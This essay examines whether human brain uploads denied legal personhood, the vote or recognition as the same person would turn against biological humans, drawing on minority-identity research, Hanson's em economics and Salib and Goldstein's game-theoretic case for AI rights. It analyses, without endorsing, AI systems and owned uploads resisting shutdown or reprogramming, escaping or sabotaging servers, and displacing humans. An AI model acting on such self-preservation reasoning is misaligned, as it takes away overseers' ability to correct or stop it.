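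### The theory of "acting white"

The idea of an oppositional identity owes much to a 1986 article by the anthropologists Signithia Fordham and John Ogbu, who wanted to explain why many able Black teenagers did badly at school. Ogbu had classed Black Americans as a "castelike" minority. Unlike immigrants, they had not chosen to join American society. A job ceiling kept them out of good positions, and they thought they could get past it only by acting together.

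*Black Students' School Success* (Fordham, 1985), an earlier draft, describes how such a group might come to define itself against the majority. White Americans had long held all Black people responsible for what any one of them did. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in 1831, for example, the authorities restricted the movements of uninvolved Black people, including children who had attended mixed Sunday schools. Black Americans turned this assumption of sameness into a source of solidarity, which Fordham calls fictive kinship, and addressed each other as "brother" and "sister". African ancestry did not guarantee membership, because people also had to show loyalty. Since the majority had claimed certain habits as its own, adopting them could look disloyal. *Contributions, Controversies, and Criticisms*, a posthumous review of Ogbu's work, notes that he later called this "cultural inversion".

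Students at the mostly Black high school in Washington that Fordham studied used "acting white" to describe habits such as speaking standard English, studying in the library, going camping and being on time. Uploads might similarly come to regard family dinners and eight hours' sleep as "playing human", and Joan could then lose friends for keeping a simulated kitchen.

The main test of the theory went against it. In *Assessing the Oppositional Culture Explanation* (1998), the sociologists James Ainsworth-Darnell and Douglas Downey compared Black, White and Asian American tenth-graders in the National Education Longitudinal Study, a federal survey that had followed a national sample of pupils since 1988. The theory predicted that Black pupils would expect less from education than White pupils, resent school more and shun classmates who did well. Instead, Black pupils were more optimistic about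 what education would do for them and reported more favourable attitudes to school. Those who said others saw them as very good students were especially likely to be popular. Teachers reported that Black pupils made less effort and were more disruptive, but Ainsworth-Darnell and Downey attributed this to the poverty many of them grew up in, not to opposition.

Pupils may have given the survey answers that adults like to hear, and someone can believe in education generally while doubting that it will benefit people like her. The economist Roland Fryer avoided part of this problem by measuring popularity through the friends that pupils named. His *Acting White*, published in Education Next, reports that White pupils with better grades had more friends, but Black and Hispanic pupils with the very best grades had fewer friends than those with slightly lower grades. He found this mainly in racially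 mixed state schools and not in mostly Black ones, like the school where Fordham worked. If he is right, members of a minority are most suspicious of each other where they mix with the majority every day and could leave their own group.

Fordham objects to how others have used the theory. In an article for the Center for American Progress, she writes that she was trying to explain how some Black children succeed, not why others fail. The evidence is consistent with peer pressure in some schools, but it doesn't show that a mistreated minority generally rejects whatever the majority values. Pupils who mock a classmate for studying are also not threatening to hurt White people. Likewise, uploads who sneered at sleep would not necessarily be dangerous.

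### Believing that others see you as less than human

Hostility can also arise more directly, from what people think the other group believes about them. In *They See Us as Less Than Human*, Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau (2016) studied metadehumanisation, the belief that another group regards one's own as less than human. Their ten studies had 3,440 participants in total, mostly Americans, with one sample of Hungarians and one of Israelis.

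In two experiments, Americans who read that Arabs or Muslims regarded Americans as less than human rated that group as less human in return. In a further experiment, leading Americans to dehumanise the other group more did not make them feel more dehumanised themselves, so the belief that one is dehumanised seems to come first. Americans who learned that Muslims saw them as fully human responded by seeing Muslims as more human.

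The evidence on aggression in these studies comes largely from surveys. Americans who felt that Arabs dehumanised them tended to dehumanise Arabs, and those who dehumanised Arabs were more willing to support measures such as torture. Kteily and colleagues found the same pattern in Hungarians' attitudes to the Roma, even after allowing for ordinary prejudice. In Israel, feeling dehumanised by Palestinians was distinct from feeling disliked by them, and it predicted support for aggression even after accounting for feeling disliked.

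Landry, Ihm and Schooler (2020), in *Hated but still human*, used an experiment to separate the two feelings. They gave each of 464 Americans one of three invented newspaper articles. One reported that Russians saw Americans as animals, another reported that Russians hated Americans, and the third described Russia's geography and wildlife. Participants then rated how evolved Russians were on a scale of figures from an ape to a modern human, how favourably they viewed Russians, and how strongly they supported hostile policies such as sanctions and military action.

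| Average response towards Russians | Seen as animals | Hated | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation (0 to 100) | 19.1 | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Prejudice (0 to 100) | 39.9 | 38.5 | 26.1 |
| Hostility (1 to 7) | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.20 |

Both hostile articles made people dislike Russians, by about the same amount. Only the one about animals made readers significantly more dehumanising and hostile than people who had read about geography. Its effect on hostility was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper's title claims that feeling dehumanised leads to more hostility than feeling hated, but the published averages imply that the 0.21-point gap between those two groups falls just short of statistical significance.

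These findings may fit a refusal of personhood better than most research on discrimination does. An estate agent who shows a Black couple houses only in Black areas treats them badly but doesn't deny that they are people. A statute that excludes uploads from its definition of "person" officially denies that they are people, and Ohio's bill would also declare them "nonsentient". Joan would know from such a law what legislators thought of her. The other two refusals convey less contempt. Governments withhold the vote from children and foreigners without questioning their humanity, and a registrar who decides that Joan is a new person still accepts her as a person.

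The comparison has limits. Nearly all the participants belonged to the majority in their own country, and most were citizens of a superpower reading about foreigners who had little control over their lives. A weak minority might be too frightened to retaliate, or might believe what others thought of it. Some evidence suggests that weaker groups dehumanise too. *The Enemy as Animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017) reports that during the 2014 war in Gaza, when Palestinians suffered far more casualties than Israelis, 354 Palestinians and 521 Israelis dehumanised each other to a similar extent. But people at war have other reasons to think badly of the enemy. *Chewing Revenge or Becoming Socially Desirable* (da Silva Rebelo, Fernández and Meneses-Falcón, 2022) describes a study in a calmer setting, in which 88 young Dutch Moroccans' awareness of Dutch people's prejudice against them influenced how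 negatively they stereotyped the Dutch.

The type of insult also differs. Most of this research studies insults that compare people with animals, whereas opponents of uploads would compare them with machines. The psychologist Nick Haslam treats these as separate forms of dehumanisation. People who liken others to animals deny them self-control and refinement, while people who liken others to machines deny them warmth and feeling. Nobody has established that being called a machine provokes as much retaliation. Uploads might also return the insult. If they thought much faster than biological humans, they could easily persuade themselves that those humans were primitive.

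### Politicised identity

A minority can also fight the majority's government without rejecting the majority. In *Politicized Collective Identity* (2001), the psychologists Bernd Simon and Bert Klandermans describe how attachment to a group becomes political. First, its members must see a grievance as shared. Joan might think that losing her pension was bad luck until she meets other uploads who have lost theirs. Then they must blame an opponent, such as the legislature or the pension funds. If they blame themselves for signing the consent form, the process stops. Finally, they must ask the wider society, including voters, judges and newspapers, to take their side.

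This appeal brings the public into the quarrel, and both sides want its support. To win it, uploads would have to argue from principles the public already accepted, such as that nobody should lose a pension without a hearing, and they would have reason to avoid frightening people. They would also be speaking as members of the society whose help they were asking for, since "we are citizens too" makes no sense from someone who has renounced the country. Martin Luther King argued this way in 1963, when he called the Declaration of Independence a promissory note on which America had defaulted and demanded that the country honor it.

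Simon and Klandermans therefore expect politicised members of a minority to identify with the wider society too, at least enough to see it as the place where they must win. Simon and Daniela Ruhs later tested this in a 2008 paper and found that people of Turkish origin in Germany who felt both Turkish and German were more politically engaged on behalf of Turks there. But *When Dual Identity Becomes a Liability* (Simon, Reichert and Grabow, 2013) reports that among Turkish and Russian migrants in Germany who felt their two identities were incompatible, those with a stronger dual identity had more sympathy for radical action. A law stating that no machine can be a human being would imply that Joan's two identities were incompatible. Uploads who still felt human might then be more open to radical politics than the theory suggests.

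Whom uploads blamed would matter too. If they blamed a hosting company or a political party, they could appeal to the rest of the public. But if they blamed biological humans in general, they would have no third party to appeal to. Public support from a few prominent biological humans could make it harder for uploads to blame the whole group.

### What leads people to protest

A grievance alone rarely leads people to protest. Becker and Tausch ask why people so often remain passive, and most research on the question compares three motives. The standard synthesis, *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), pooled 182 results. People were more willing to act if they thought their group suffered an injustice, if they identified with the group, and if they believed that acting together could succeed. Each motive correlated moderately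 with collective action, at about 0.35, and each still mattered after allowing for the other two.

Feeling angry about an injustice predicted action better than merely judging that one existed. A politicised identity, such as being a feminist, predicted it better than an ordinary one, such as being a woman. Van Zomeren and colleagues separated sudden setbacks, such as a factory closure, from long-standing disadvantages, such as those of an ethnic minority. A sense of injustice and a belief that action would succeed predicted action against setbacks better than action against lasting disadvantages, while identity predicted both. If uploads lacked personhood from the start, they would have a long-standing disadvantage, so a movement might depend heavily on how attached they were to each other. Joan's loss of rights, though, might count as a sudden setback.

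Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren repeated the exercise in 2021 with 1,235 results from over 123,000 people. *Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity as Moderators of the Relationship* reports that they confirmed the three motives and a fourth, moral conviction, across different groups and cultures, with some differences between cultures. Moral conviction could motivate people who had suffered nothing themselves, including biological humans who thought the law was wrong. Much of this research measures whether people say they would protest, and many who say they would do not.

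Most of the studies also come from democracies, where protest is fairly safe, whereas uploads might risk deletion. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) describes surveys of protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey. Those who expected harsher repression were generally more committed to further protest. They also tended to have more outrage, a more politicised identity and a stronger sense of moral duty. But everyone surveyed had already protested, so the results tell us little about people who stayed at home out of fear. If a government threatened to switch off uploads who campaigned, most uploads might stay silent while the rest became more determined to oppose it.

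### Minority attachment and faith in the system

If growing attached to a minority turned people against society, attached members should consider society less fair. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of research on this question, covering 84 papers and 359 effect sizes from 395,855 people. System justification means supporting existing social arrangements. Researchers typically measure it by how much people agree with statements such as "In general, I find society to be fair".

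Two theories make different predictions about how attachment to a disadvantaged group relates to support for the system. System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that everyone has some need to believe that the system is just. It predicts a negative correlation because attachment to a disadvantaged group interferes with this need: accepting the system means accepting that one's own group deserves its place. The social identity model of system attitudes, which several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis developed, predicts a positive correlation where people regard the hierarchy as stable and legitimate, for example because they hope their group can rise within it.

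Across all groups the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.11, but in low-status groups it was close to zero. That average concealed large differences between kinds of identity:

| What members of low-status groups identified with | Number of results | Correlation with supporting the system |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | 15 | about 0.30 |
| An ordinary subgroup, such as women or an ethnic minority | 129 | −0.02, not significant |
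| A politicised subgroup, such as feminists | 22 | about −0.33 |

The result for ordinary subgroups supports neither theory in its simplest form. It is also the most reassuring result for biological humans, because it suggests that Joan's attachment to other uploads would barely predict whether she accepted the social order. Her attachment to the wider society, or to a political movement, would predict this far better.

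The correlation for politicised identities is partly a matter of definition, because someone who calls herself a feminist has usually already decided that society treats women unfairly. It doesn't show that joining a movement changes what people think of society. People can also think a system is unjust without hating those who benefit from it, as most feminists' marriages and friendships with men show.

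Caricati and colleagues then looked for conditions that might change the result for ordinary subgroups. They found a small positive correlation, 0.11, in hierarchies that have changed little in recent decades, and one of 0.14 in hierarchies that people might think reflect achievement. In changing or arbitrary hierarchies, the correlation was about −0.03. But the researchers classified the hierarchies themselves instead of asking participants, and the two classifications overlap heavily. They counted social class and university rankings as both stable and earned, and gender and ethnicity as both changing and arbitrary, so we can't tell from this analysis whether stability or legitimacy matters more. Uploads would probably dispute their status from the beginning, which puts them closer to the groups with almost no correlation.

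### Inclusion, withdrawal or hostility

Protest for inclusion is the most likely response from people who identify with both the minority and the wider society, are angry about a particular injustice and believe they can win. The largest group of Russian speakers in the Estonian survey fits this description, as its members are loyal to the state and actively defend minority rights. People like this need some evidence that protest works, such as an occasional victory in court.

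People may withdraw when they disidentify with the wider society, as Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues concluded, or when they no longer expect their actions to make a difference. Weak ties to the minority make withdrawal even more likely, because an upload who avoids other uploads will have nobody to protest with.

Hostility and protest have different emotional bases. In *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), Nicole Tausch, Julia Becker and colleagues studied German students opposed to tuition fees, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain. Anger mainly predicted peaceful action, such as demonstrations. Support for violence or other radical action was related to contempt, and tended to be stronger among people who doubted peaceful methods would work. People who are angry with someone usually want that person to behave better, whereas contempt implies that improvement is impossible. Feeling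 dehumanised may encourage contempt, though these studies did not test that link.

Hopelessness therefore predicts both withdrawal and hostility, and nobody can yet reliably say which a particular person will choose. The two can also occur together. Da Silva Rebelo and colleagues showed drawings of racist incidents to 509 Latin American migrants in Madrid, 74 percent of whom had no residence permit, and measured how they dwelt on anger. Those aged 18 to 29 were more likely to hold grudges or think about revenge, and they also showed more despair and social isolation. The researchers recruited participants through charities, so the sample may have included an unusually high share of people in difficulty, and thinking about revenge doesn't mean a person will take it.

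Isolated people may also be drawn to extremism. The same paper cites a survey by Sarah Lyons-Padilla and colleagues of 198 Muslims in the United States who were immigrants or the children of immigrants. Those who felt they belonged to neither their heritage culture nor American culture were more likely to feel that their lives lacked significance, and people who felt this way tended to show more support for extremist groups. Discrimination made the loss of significance worse. The survey measured sympathy for a hypothetical group, not membership of a real one, but it suggests that an upload with no community of her own might be easier for an extremist to recruit.

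## Whether the findings carry over to uploads

The fear that uploads would turn against the people who refused them depends on six claims, and the human evidence supports some of them much better than others:

1. Governments, and perhaps families, would refuse uploads legal personhood, the vote or recognition of continuity.
2. Uploads would regard the refusal as unjust and lasting.
3. They would see all uploads as one group.
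4. They would have no way out of that group.
5. They would therefore identify with it more strongly.
6. Their identification would turn into hostility towards biological humans.

Uploads might differ from human minorities in ways that are relevant to each claim of the rejection-identification model. Even if one claim were false for uploads, they could still become hostile. In the model, perceived prejudice raises hostility directly, so uploads could come to resent biological humans without growing any fonder of each other.

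### How likely the refusals are

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) argues that most people would not see uploads as human, and that the law would follow public opinion. He thinks empathy exists mainly to encourage cooperation between humans and extends only weakly to anything else. He offered on Econlib (2017) to bet that no country of more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job. He would not be persuaded by surveys showing sympathy for uploads, because most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He also doubts that uploads would be conscious, and a public that shared his doubt would have little reason to object to how companies treated uploads.

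One of Caplan's readers replied that people would almost certainly regard an emulated human as human. Neither of them has much evidence, but the existing laws on AI and on death favour Caplan, at least for the first uploads. His argument is weakest for refusals by relatives, because a son who hears an upload speak in his mother's voice is judging that upload rather than non-humans in general.

### Whether uploads would resent them

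Joan would have good reason to feel wronged. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson says that somebody would have to convince an upload that it was the emulation, since its last memory would be of being the human. Joan would remember having full rights, and few of the minorities that psychologists have surveyed lost theirs overnight. She would be even more surprised than the Ingrian Finns who had expected a warmer welcome in Finland.

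But companies might not upload people like Joan. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies ordinary economics to a world in which "ems", his word for brain emulations, do most jobs. An employer with a thousand vacancies would copy one excellent worker a thousand times, and could also choose for temperament. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expects uploads to be unusually relaxed about deletion, because people who mind it would not volunteer for short jobs that end in deletion, and so would rarely be copied. The book's website says that most ems think it is good to be an em. Caplan expects owners to keep selecting for docility, as farmers do with animals, so he sees little risk of an organised rebellion.

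If Hanson and Caplan are right about selection, studies of ordinary people would exaggerate how much uploads resent the refusals. But Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before AI could do most human work, and that order now looks unlikely. Salib and Goldstein (2026) report in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the head of OpenAI expects AI to outperform people at most valuable work before 2029, and that the head of Google DeepMind sees a 50% chance of this by 2030. A human upload is much further away. Companies with such AI would have little use for many copies of office workers, so a larger share of uploads would be people like Joan, who had herself scanned for her own reasons.

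Owners might also edit uploads. A company that could find Joan's grievance in her file could remove it, and the evidence from humans doesn't show how an edited mind would react to rejection. Such editing may be much harder than emulation, because engineers could copy a brain accurately without knowing how it stores a grudge. If it did become possible, biological humans could no longer assume that an upload's friendliness was her own, and uploads would have a reason to fear whoever held their files.

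A refusal of personhood would feel longer to an upload that runs faster. If a government promised to review its law in five years, an upload running at 100 times human speed would experience a 500-year wait. At 1,000 times human speed, Joan would experience 19 years between her children's Sunday calls, and she might drift away from them even if they and the law accepted her completely. An upload running at normal human speed would have neither problem, so a hosting company's choice of speed might affect her loyalty as much as the law does.

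### When other people decide who someone is

Most studies of rejection concern membership of a group, whereas denying an upload's continuity means denying that she is the same person as the original. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that whether she is the same person depends largely on other people. In their view, shared belief settles whether others should give the upload the dead woman's roles, rights and duties, just as it settles who is prime minister. They think other people also influence the separate question of whether the upload experiences herself as the same continuing person, because others hold many of a person's memories and remind her of what she has forgotten.

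Bamford and Danaher use the Dalai Lama as their main example to show that a community can sustain one identity across two bodies without any technology. Tibetan Buddhists recognised a two-year-old boy as the reincarnation of the previous Dalai Lama, and the dead man's disciples brought the boy up to continue the line. He came to think of himself as part of it. The argument doesn't require readers to believe in reincarnation.

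They also compare two men with severe amnesia. Scott Bolzan's family helped him resume his old life. Benjaman Kyle had nobody who knew him, and in such cases, they write, "a new personal identity must be forged". If the same is true of uploads, an upload whom everyone refused to treat as the original person might eventually become a different one.

Joan would be harder to persuade than Kyle because she would have all her memories. Lal Bihari kept insisting on who he was throughout the 18 years he was officially dead. Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far their argument goes. Bamford thinks there are no facts about identity beyond what people believe, while Danaher suspects this leaves something out.

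Acceptance might not be permanent either. Kent compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genetics, people could reasonably have said that if a mother and one of her recent partners agreed he was the child's father, then he was. DNA then supplied a further fact that many people find decisive. A future science of consciousness might do the same for uploads, and a family that had accepted Joan for 20 years might change its mind because of it.

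If Bamford and Danaher are even partly right, uploads would have a reason to stay together that most minorities lack. If Joan's family and the registrar both called her an impostor, other uploads might be the only people who accepted that she was Joan. A Turkish teenager in Germany doesn't need other Turks to confirm that he is the boy on his birth certificate. Joan's children could also meet this need by accepting her, which makes families more important for uploads than the studies of ethnic minorities would suggest.

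Some uploads would have no family to accept them. Bamford and Danaher expect people to believe more readily that a person has been transferred if the new body resembles the old one, the change is gradual, and the person is not absent for long. An upload made from a brain stored for 80 years would fail at least two of these conditions. Everyone who remembered her would probably be dead, and her memories of loving particular biological humans would give her little reason to care about the people now living around her.

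### One group or many clans

A law that treats all uploads alike might lead them to think of themselves as one group, as shared treatment seems to have done for Russian speakers in the Baltic states and for international students. Unlike the people in those groups, though, uploads might have copies of themselves to turn to.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects uploads to feel "strong clan loyalty" to copies of the same original person. In his book, he calls these clans a natural unit for finance, legal liability and political representation. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he expects almost all uploads to descend from at most about a thousand people, with billions or even trillions of copies in some clans. His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) adds that uploads would define themselves less by their individual abilities and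 more by their team at work. Shulman goes further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related uploads ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

In such a world, "we uploads" might mean little to anyone. An upload could have strong ties to her clan, weaker ones to her team, and none to a stranger's copies on another company's servers. Clans would compete for work, and a reader of Hanson's blog worried that they would be constantly at war. Biological humans might then have allies among the uploads in any dispute.

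Divided uploads could still be dangerous, because a single clan might be large enough to cause harm. Human movements have to persuade each recruit that they share a grievance, but the copies of one aggrieved upload would need no persuading. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if millions of AI copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they are in effect one decision-maker.

Copies of Joan would not have identical goals in that sense. Each would want her husband back for herself, and they would compete for the pension even though they agreed about the pension law. Hanson's clans might avoid this problem because he imagines workers with few ties outside the clan. Loyalty among copies could be weaker where the original had a family and a house.

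### Ways out

Joan could not return to her old body. She could pass as a biological human online, but only while she ran at roughly human speed, and passing would not protect her from a law that covered every upload.

Joan might also emigrate by sending her file to a country with a better law. Unlike a human refugee, she would leave a copy of herself behind unless someone deleted the file at home. One Joan would be free, and the other would still be on the company's server, knowing that she had nearly escaped. The company might also treat the transfer as theft.

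In laboratory studies, people identify more with a group they can't leave. This finding gives no clear prediction for uploads, because they could escape some kinds of mistreatment and not others.

### How much identification might rise

The 1999 survey of African Americans found a correlation of 0.26 between past discrimination and identification with the minority. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that this correlation was entirely causal, and that the refusals raised perceived rejection by one standard deviation for every upload. Average identification would rise by 0.26 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve and their spread stayed the same, the share of uploads above a cut-off one standard deviation over the old average would change as follows:

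before: 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16 percent

after: 1 − Φ(1 − 0.26) = 1 − Φ(0.74) ≈ 23 percent

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. Among 1,000 uploads, about 70 more would be strongly attached to the group, and about 770 would still be below the cut-off.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The same survey found a correlation of only 0.09 between expected prejudice and identification, which would raise the share to 18 percent. But losing legal personhood might raise perceived rejection by far more than one standard deviation. A rise of three, with the original correlation of 0.26, would put 41 percent above the cut-off. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far outside the observed range. The correlation with hostility towards the majority was stronger, at 0.43, so a rise of one standard deviation would increase the share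 of unusually hostile uploads from 16 to 28 percent. However, the survey measured hostility with a questionnaire and did not measure violence.

Copying could overwhelm all these effects. After the refusals, 230 of the 1,000 uploads are above the cut-off for identification. If a company then makes 1,000 copies of an upload who is above the cut-off, the share above it rises to just over 60 percent. If the copied upload is below the cut-off, the share falls to under 12 percent. Whoever decided which uploads to copy would have more influence over the average upload's loyalties than the refusals did. Statistics about human minorities describe many separate people whose differences partly cancel out, whereas most of an upload population might be copies of one person.

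### Ties that restrain hostility

Attachment to a minority is a poor predictor of hostility to the majority, and uploads' memories might weaken the connection further. Joan would have spent 71 years as a biological human, and many of the people she loved, including her children, would still be biological humans, so she would be blaming them too if she blamed biological humans as a group.

In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson suggests that uploads may be reluctant to exterminate humans or seize their property if both groups share legal, financial and political systems and keep up social ties. An upload with savings in the same banks as everyone else, for example, would lose money in a financial collapse.

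The three refusals would cut many of these links. This might remove uploads' reasons to keep the peace and so make them more dangerous, even if the refusals had no effect on how uploads felt about each other.

### Conflict over interests

On this explanation, uploads would fight because they stood to gain from it. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, develop the argument for AI systems whose goals differ from those of humans. They say such systems would not need to be conscious or hate anyone to fight. A company owns its AI under existing law and wants all the value the AI can produce, so it has good reason to shut down or reprogram a system that spends effort on its own goals. The AI has equally good reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is shut down.

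Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either tries to disempower the other for good or leaves it alone. They chose the figures to illustrate the situation, and only their order matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

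Much of this applies to Joan if her hosting company owns her. She wants to spend Sunday talking to her children, and the company wants her to draw maps. If the company can replace her with an upload who has no children, she has a motive to escape or sabotage the server, even if she has never thought of herself as a member of a minority.

But Joan differs from the AI in the model because she cares about what happens to biological humans. Suppose she counts their payoff at some fraction of her own. If they leave her alone, she gets 5,000 by attacking, or 3,000 plus that fraction of their 3,000 by leaving them alone, so she does better not to attack if the fraction is more than two-thirds. If they attack, a fraction above a quarter is enough to stop her from hitting back. These thresholds depend on invented figures, but they show how identity and interests are connected. An upload who disidentified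 from humanity would give less weight to humans' losses, so the same conflict of interests would be more likely to end in an attack. Companies could safely exploit an upload who cared deeply about humans, which is a reason to expect that some would.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If hostility comes from rejection, officially acknowledging that uploads are people should help even if it brings them no material benefit. Salib and Goldstein doubt that protection alone would be enough. They find that giving AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed could prevent conflict only under some assumptions about the payoffs. Such a right makes the AI better off and humans worse off, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

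They propose instead that AI should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. These rights would let humans and AI trade, which benefits both sides. Humans might offer computing power for a new medicine, for example. As each bargain leads to others, the expected value of continued trade eventually exceeds what either side could gain by attacking. Both sides could still attack if each expected the other to, so the law would also signal that humans meant to cooperate.

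On this account, refusing personhood is by far the most dangerous of the three refusals, because only legal persons can enforce a contract. Refusing the vote matters less. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about political rights, and note that governments seldom tax foreign companies and non-citizens so heavily that their property rights become worthless. They don't discuss continuity, but an upload who lost her house could more easily accept being a new person if she could earn another house.

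Some of the human evidence fits this account. Immigrants who were narrowly denied citizenship in Swiss referendums kept most of their practical rights, and years later they were no more distrustful than those who narrowly won. But interests can't explain why having to sign for citizenship made young people in France feel less French, since nearly all of them received it anyway. For uploads, interests may predict whether they would attack anyone better than recognition does, but recognition may be the better predictor of whether they would still feel human.

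The argument from trade also has a weak point for uploads, because it works only if each side has something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that even when AI is better than humans at everything, it may still gain by leaving some tasks to humans and concentrating on what it does best. But Joan might have little to sell if AI could draw maps for less than it costs to run her. She would still be valuable to her family, but contract law does not protect that kind of value.

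### The risks of granting rights

Rights would make uploads more powerful, because an upload who can own property can buy computing power, influence and perhaps weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that what matters is whether an attack would leave the attacker better off than continued trade, not whether it would succeed. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could expect to end up with 40 percent on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. They also argue that rights make punishment possible, because fines can deter an AI with money to lose but not one that owns nothing and already expects deletion.

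Their reassurance covers only systems of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side, and not those powerful enough to defeat humanity at little risk. For the same reason, they would withhold three rights that many humans have: to improve one's own abilities, to reproduce and to keep one's affairs private. A self-improving system might soon have no need to trade, unlimited copying could let one system multiply into a vast coordinated force, and secrecy would make it harder for humans to judge how powerful a system was.

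These limits would be harder to impose on uploads than on AI. Before she was scanned, Joan could take an evening class, have a child and close her curtains. Losing privacy would be especially painful, since anyone inspecting her file might be able to read her thoughts. A government could reasonably license copying and limit how fast uploads ran. But the more it withheld for the sake of safety, the more it would resemble the governments whose refusals the human studies describe.

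Uploads with full rights could also displace biological humans even if they felt no hostility and their scans were accurate. They might outnumber biological humans, win elections and come to own most of the economy, all legally. Bostrom and Shulman have pointed out that a digital mind might need far fewer resources than a biological human to live an equally good life. Uploads with ordinary human values could therefore decide, with good intentions, that land and energy would do more good if uploads used them.

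Competition between copies might push wages down to the cost of electricity and server space, leaving most uploads too poor to buy anything else. Uploads might also support biological humans as people support elderly parents, especially if it took only a tiny part of their wealth, but this would depend on whether they saw biological humans as family. Refusing uploads rights to stop them from displacing biological humans could weaken that family feeling, making uploads less likely to support the people they did displace.

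Governments would also find rights easier to grant than to take back. If they gave uploads the vote and later regretted it, they would have to take it from people who were used to having it and might by then be a majority. This is a reason to begin with contract and property rights, which uploads need to trade, and to settle the voting rules for copies before the first election open to them.

A more drastic proposal is to give uploads their own territory. They would have full political rights there but no vote among biological humans. This would protect biological humans from being outvoted for as long as uploads respected the border. It would also give uploads a government and perhaps an army, and make a separate identity official, so Joan could visit her children only as a foreigner.
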